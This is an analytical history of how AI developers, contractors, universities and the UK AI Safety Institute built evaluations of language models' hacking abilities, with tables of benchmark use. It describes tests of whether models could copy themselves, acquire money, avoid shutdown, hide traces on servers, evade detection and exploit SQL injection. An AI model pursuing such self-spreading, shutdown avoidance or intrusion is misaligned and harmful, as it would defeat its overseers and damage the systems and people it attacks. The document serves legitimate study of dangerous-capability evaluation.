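OpenAI tested GPT-4's hacking ability before releasing the model in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 outside experts helped examine the model, including security specialists under contract. The specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws or finding its way through a network. The system card gives no scores, so nobody can compare the results with later ones.

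OpenAI based its choice of tests partly on risks already seen in language models and partly on its users' interests. It acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Academic opinion may therefore have had some influence on the tests from the start, months before the Vienna group's paper.

The system card also describes an early agent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code and pass work to copies of itself. The worry was that people might lose control of a model, so ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines, acquire money and avoid shutdown. The tasks included phishing a particular person and hiding traces on a server. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at surviving and spreading by itself.

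In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed hacking first in a table of nine dangerous capabilities. Their description covered finding flaws, writing exploits, evading detection inside a network and inserting subtle bugs into code. They reasoned that developers might unintentionally give a model such skills, and that people could then misuse those skills. They cited a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on misuse, and mentioned OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 as an early example of the work they wanted.

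Anthropic came closer to a concrete test. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) listed hacking among the ways people might use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company was working on biological weapons first and expected to develop hacking tests with outside experts "in the near future". But an appendix on whether a model could survive and spread by itself contained five sample tasks for an agent. One was to exploit a database flaw in a mock web service, and another was to spread to poorly protected machines on a test network.

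The database task used SQL injection, one of the types of flaw that the Illinois group built into its practice websites five months later. Anthropic planned to allow the agent up to about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time, whereas an average Illinois attempt on real software cost $3.52. The agent would pass a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, it would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Passing half the tasks would count as a warning sign.

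Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders, so they show what it had in mind rather than what it had measured. ARC Evals, ARC's testing team, advised Anthropic on their design. When Anthropic announced the policy, it also credited the team with originating this kind of framework.

Governments gave similar reasons. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) names "cyber-criminality" among the harmful uses that the new institute's first tests would probably cover. It refers readers to a government paper on advanced AI from the previous month for a discussion of the risks.

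In December, OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework because it believed the scientific study of catastrophic AI risks had "fallen far short of where we need to be". Cybersecurity was the first of the framework's four risk categories, and OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023).

The GPT-4 tests and the May 2023 paper came before the Vienna study, so neither that study nor any later university study can have prompted them. The documents from September to December could have drawn on the Vienna and Singapore papers, but the reasons they give are broad concerns about misuse, catastrophe and loss of control. By February 2024 developers had committed to testing for hacking but had published little about how they would do it, so universities could still influence the methods.

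### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind published its tests in March 2024 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues. Phuong had also co-written the May 2023 paper and was already leading a DeepMind test of whether models could manipulate people.

*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that DeepMind's hacking tests included puzzles from InterCode-CTF, the Princeton-led set of school-level tasks. Gemini 1.0 solved about 30% of the puzzles DeepMind used. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini* (2023), describes the company's hacking tests in general terms. This description comes from a revised version of the report, since it mentions Gemini Advanced, which Google launched in February 2024. With access to a command line, the strongest models could solve various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled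 with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning. The testers also checked whether the models could recognise security patches and spot flaws in source code.

The technical report cites Shevlane and colleagues to explain what dangerous capabilities are and why Google tested for them. That paper was written largely by AI developers' staff, but at least one of the tests came from a university.

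Fang and colleagues at Illinois said the DeepMind study was done around the same time as their own. They guessed that the prompt explained most of the gap between the two agents, which is plausible because their own agent depended heavily on its prompt and documents.

Other differences could explain much of the gap. The Illinois scores of 73% and 87% are based on five attempts at each flaw. Per attempt, the rates were 43% and 40%, much closer to DeepMind's 30%. The two groups also used different models on different targets. On the full InterCode-CTF set, GPT-4 had solved 40% of the tasks with a simple prompt, so Gemini 1.0 may have been somewhat worse at hacking.

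Running each group's agent on the other's tasks would have shown how much the scaffold mattered, but neither group had published enough detail for outsiders to do this.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, also from March 2024, included a separate evaluation of hacking. The first Illinois paper was only about a month old then, so Anthropic and DeepMind probably didn't design their tests in response to it.

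### Private tests and their suppliers

Many of the tests that developers use are private. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a published test could stop being a useful sign of risk if developers trained on it, by accident or to pass an audit. They suggested keeping some tests private.

Training a model on a test can make the test unreliable, as happened with OpenAI's *gpt-oss* models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested the models on a cyber range and on puzzles at high-school, college and professional level. It also trained a version specifically for hacking, presumably to find out what attackers could achieve by downloading and retraining the models, which anyone can do. That version had trained on the college-level puzzles, so OpenAI left out its score on them.

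OpenAI also cited its puzzle scores in a public warning. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its framework.

Some developers get hacking tests from a contractor called Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. People at the company were working on AI security before the Illinois papers appeared. Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs co-wrote a report about protecting models from theft, and Anthropic's 2023 policy drew on it before it was published.

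In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind identified the bottlenecks in real attacks and then chose 50 of the contractor's tasks to match those bottlenecks. Some tasks required the agent to avoid detection, which university benchmarks rarely tested at the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50.

| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

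The model often made simple mistakes, such as inventing nonexistent program options. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about staying hidden and 30% of those about developing malware. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could not yet give attackers a breakthrough, but expected that this conclusion would need regular retesting.

Irregular also tested Beam, the first model from the AI company Reflection, before its release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives success rates of 43% to 60% on Irregular's single tasks, but Beam completed none of the scenarios that required a whole attack.

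Outsiders can't inspect private tasks, so they have to trust the developer and the contractor about how hard the tasks are. The contractor also has a commercial interest in keeping its clients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers have no standard tools or scaffolds for these exercises, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare.

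HackTheBox is another supplier. Amazon tested its Nova model on private HackTheBox challenges as well as on Cybench. Meta used Cybench, along with selected HackTheBox challenges and its own exploit tasks, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). It wanted to know whether its model had the skills to break into a well-protected company or exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Meta acknowledged that the three sets together covered too little of what an attacker does inside a large organisation.

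The British institute had to build its tests almost from scratch. According to an AISI progress report, its parent department had only one AI researcher in June 2023. About eight months later, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had recruited 23 technical researchers, had 22 partner organisations helping with its evaluations, and had begun testing models for harmful capabilities before release.

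That work must have begun before the first Illinois paper could have had much effect, although the progress report does not list hacking among the capabilities tested. Ghanem recalls that the institute commissioned its own puzzles before adapting public ones, which fits these dates.

People also carried ideas about testing from developers to government. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI when she co-organised the February 2023 workshop and co-wrote the May 2023 paper with Shevlane. She joined the British government's team in October 2023 and had become the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024.

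### How much current testing comes from universities

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its February 2026 report lists nine public benchmarks that members cite in connection with hacking risk. Three are university tests in which agents attack software or solve hacking puzzles: Cybench, cited by Amazon, Anthropic and Meta; CVE-Bench, cited by OpenAI; and CyberGym, cited by Anthropic. University researchers also wrote or co-wrote another four, which mainly test security knowledge. The other two are Meta's own suite and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI selected from a Princeton benchmark.

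On this count, universities contributed to eight of the nine public benchmarks. But such a list is bound to favour universities, because they publish their tests while companies and contractors often don't. Counting the sets of practical hacking tests in individual assessments gives a fairer estimate.

| Developer and model | Sets of practical hacking tests | Built by a university |
|---|---|---|
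| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Irregular's tasks | 0 of 1 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Puzzles; cyber range | 0 of 2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Puzzles; cyber range; CVE-Bench | 1 of 3 |
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | Private HackTheBox challenges; Cybench | 1 of 2 |
| Meta, Code World Model | HackTheBox selection; internal tasks; Cybench | 1 of 3 |

Universities built three of these 11 sets, or 27%. The table omits Anthropic, which has used at least three university tests (Cybench, CyberGym and the Carnegie Mellon networks), so including it would raise the share. A quarter to a half is a reasonable guess for 2025 and early 2026, but it is uncertain because the table covers only five assessments and no models released in the second half of 2026. The count also gives a set of 40 puzzles the same weight as a whole cyber range and relies on the assumption that no university built OpenAI's puzzles.

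Even with complete records, which tests came from universities would depend on what counts as a university test. HackTheBox wrote 17 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and it also supplies Amazon and Meta directly. CyberGym uses records from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. An Anthropic researcher helped with the Carnegie Mellon study. For Cybench and CyberGym, the university researchers mainly chose existing material, made it run reliably and set a common way of scoring it.

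The appendix to the Frontier Model Forum report lists over 40 public documents on hacking evaluations. It includes Cybench, CVE-Bench, CyberGym, the Carnegie Mellon study and the puzzle sets from New York and Princeton. It leaves out PentestGPT, the Vienna studies and the three Illinois papers of 2024. The Forum says the list isn't comprehensive, so a single omission would mean little, but the pattern suggests that companies give most attention to university work they can run on their own models.

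### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for this history. Developers may test for hacking because university studies showed that models could do it. Others may have already decided that models should be tested for hacking, and academics then supplied the tests. Or universities and developers may have responded separately to the same new models, sometimes with support from the same funders. The documents fit the second explanation best, though each has something in its favour.

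OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for hacking, and Anthropic had published a task with a web flaw, before the Illinois group released anything on the subject. These dates are strong evidence that academic work did not prompt developers to begin testing.

The case for academic influence is stronger for the kind of test developers used. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss card listed puzzles and a cyber range. By November, OpenAI was also using CVE-Bench, and the Illinois group had been arguing since 2024 that puzzles were a poor substitute for real software. Academics may have changed what OpenAI measured, but the two sets of tests were for different kinds of model, and OpenAI has not said why it added the benchmark.

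If academics include people who study AI policy and risk, they also had an earlier influence. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge were among the main contributors to the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and four of the May 2023 paper's 21 authors gave university affiliations. They helped put hacking on the list of dangers, but they did not build the hacking agents.

Academics supplied the hacking tests that developers used. The clearest early example is DeepMind's work on Gemini. The technical report cites the May 2023 paper as its reason for testing, and the puzzles came from Princeton's group. Developers later used Cybench, CyberGym and the Carnegie Mellon networks, which also came from academics. Developers already had safety frameworks when they adopted these tests, and public benchmarks gave them scores that outsiders could compare and check.

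However, developers may not have needed the universities. Irregular, HackTheBox and the companies' own staff were producing similar tests, and supplied more than half of those counted above. Without Cybench, Amazon and Meta could probably have used more HackTheBox challenges, though they would not have had Cybench's published human solving times.

Supplying tests can also influence which dangers developers measure. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' frameworks share two main concerns, that AI will help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and that it will conduct whole attacks by itself. Nearly all the university benchmarks measure an agent working alone, which a program can score easily. Measuring help to novices requires an experiment that compares people with and without AI. Only two documents in the Forum's list include one, and both concern Meta's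 Llama 3 models. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* reports that Meta found little risk from Llama 3.1's help to human attackers. Developers' private puzzles are also biased towards agents working alone, so universities aren't solely responsible for the imbalance, but having many ready-made tests for one danger makes it easier to neglect the other.

**Academics and developers responded to the same models and funders.** The best evidence is that OpenAI's contractors, ARC and the groups in Singapore and Illinois all tested GPT-4. The Illinois and DeepMind papers also came out within weeks of each other. The April 2024 Illinois paper cites DeepMind's new study but not the May 2023 paper or any developer's safety framework, which suggests that the Illinois group had not taken its question from them. Open Philanthropy partly funded both the Illinois and the Stanford work.

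Shared funding explains only some of the work, since CyberGym seems to have received no money from such a foundation. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because almost everyone who studies language models tests the newest ones. It explains well why so many groups took up hacking at about the same time, but not why DeepMind's testers used Princeton's puzzles or why three companies chose Cybench. Those choices depended on particular university groups having built and published tests that others could run.
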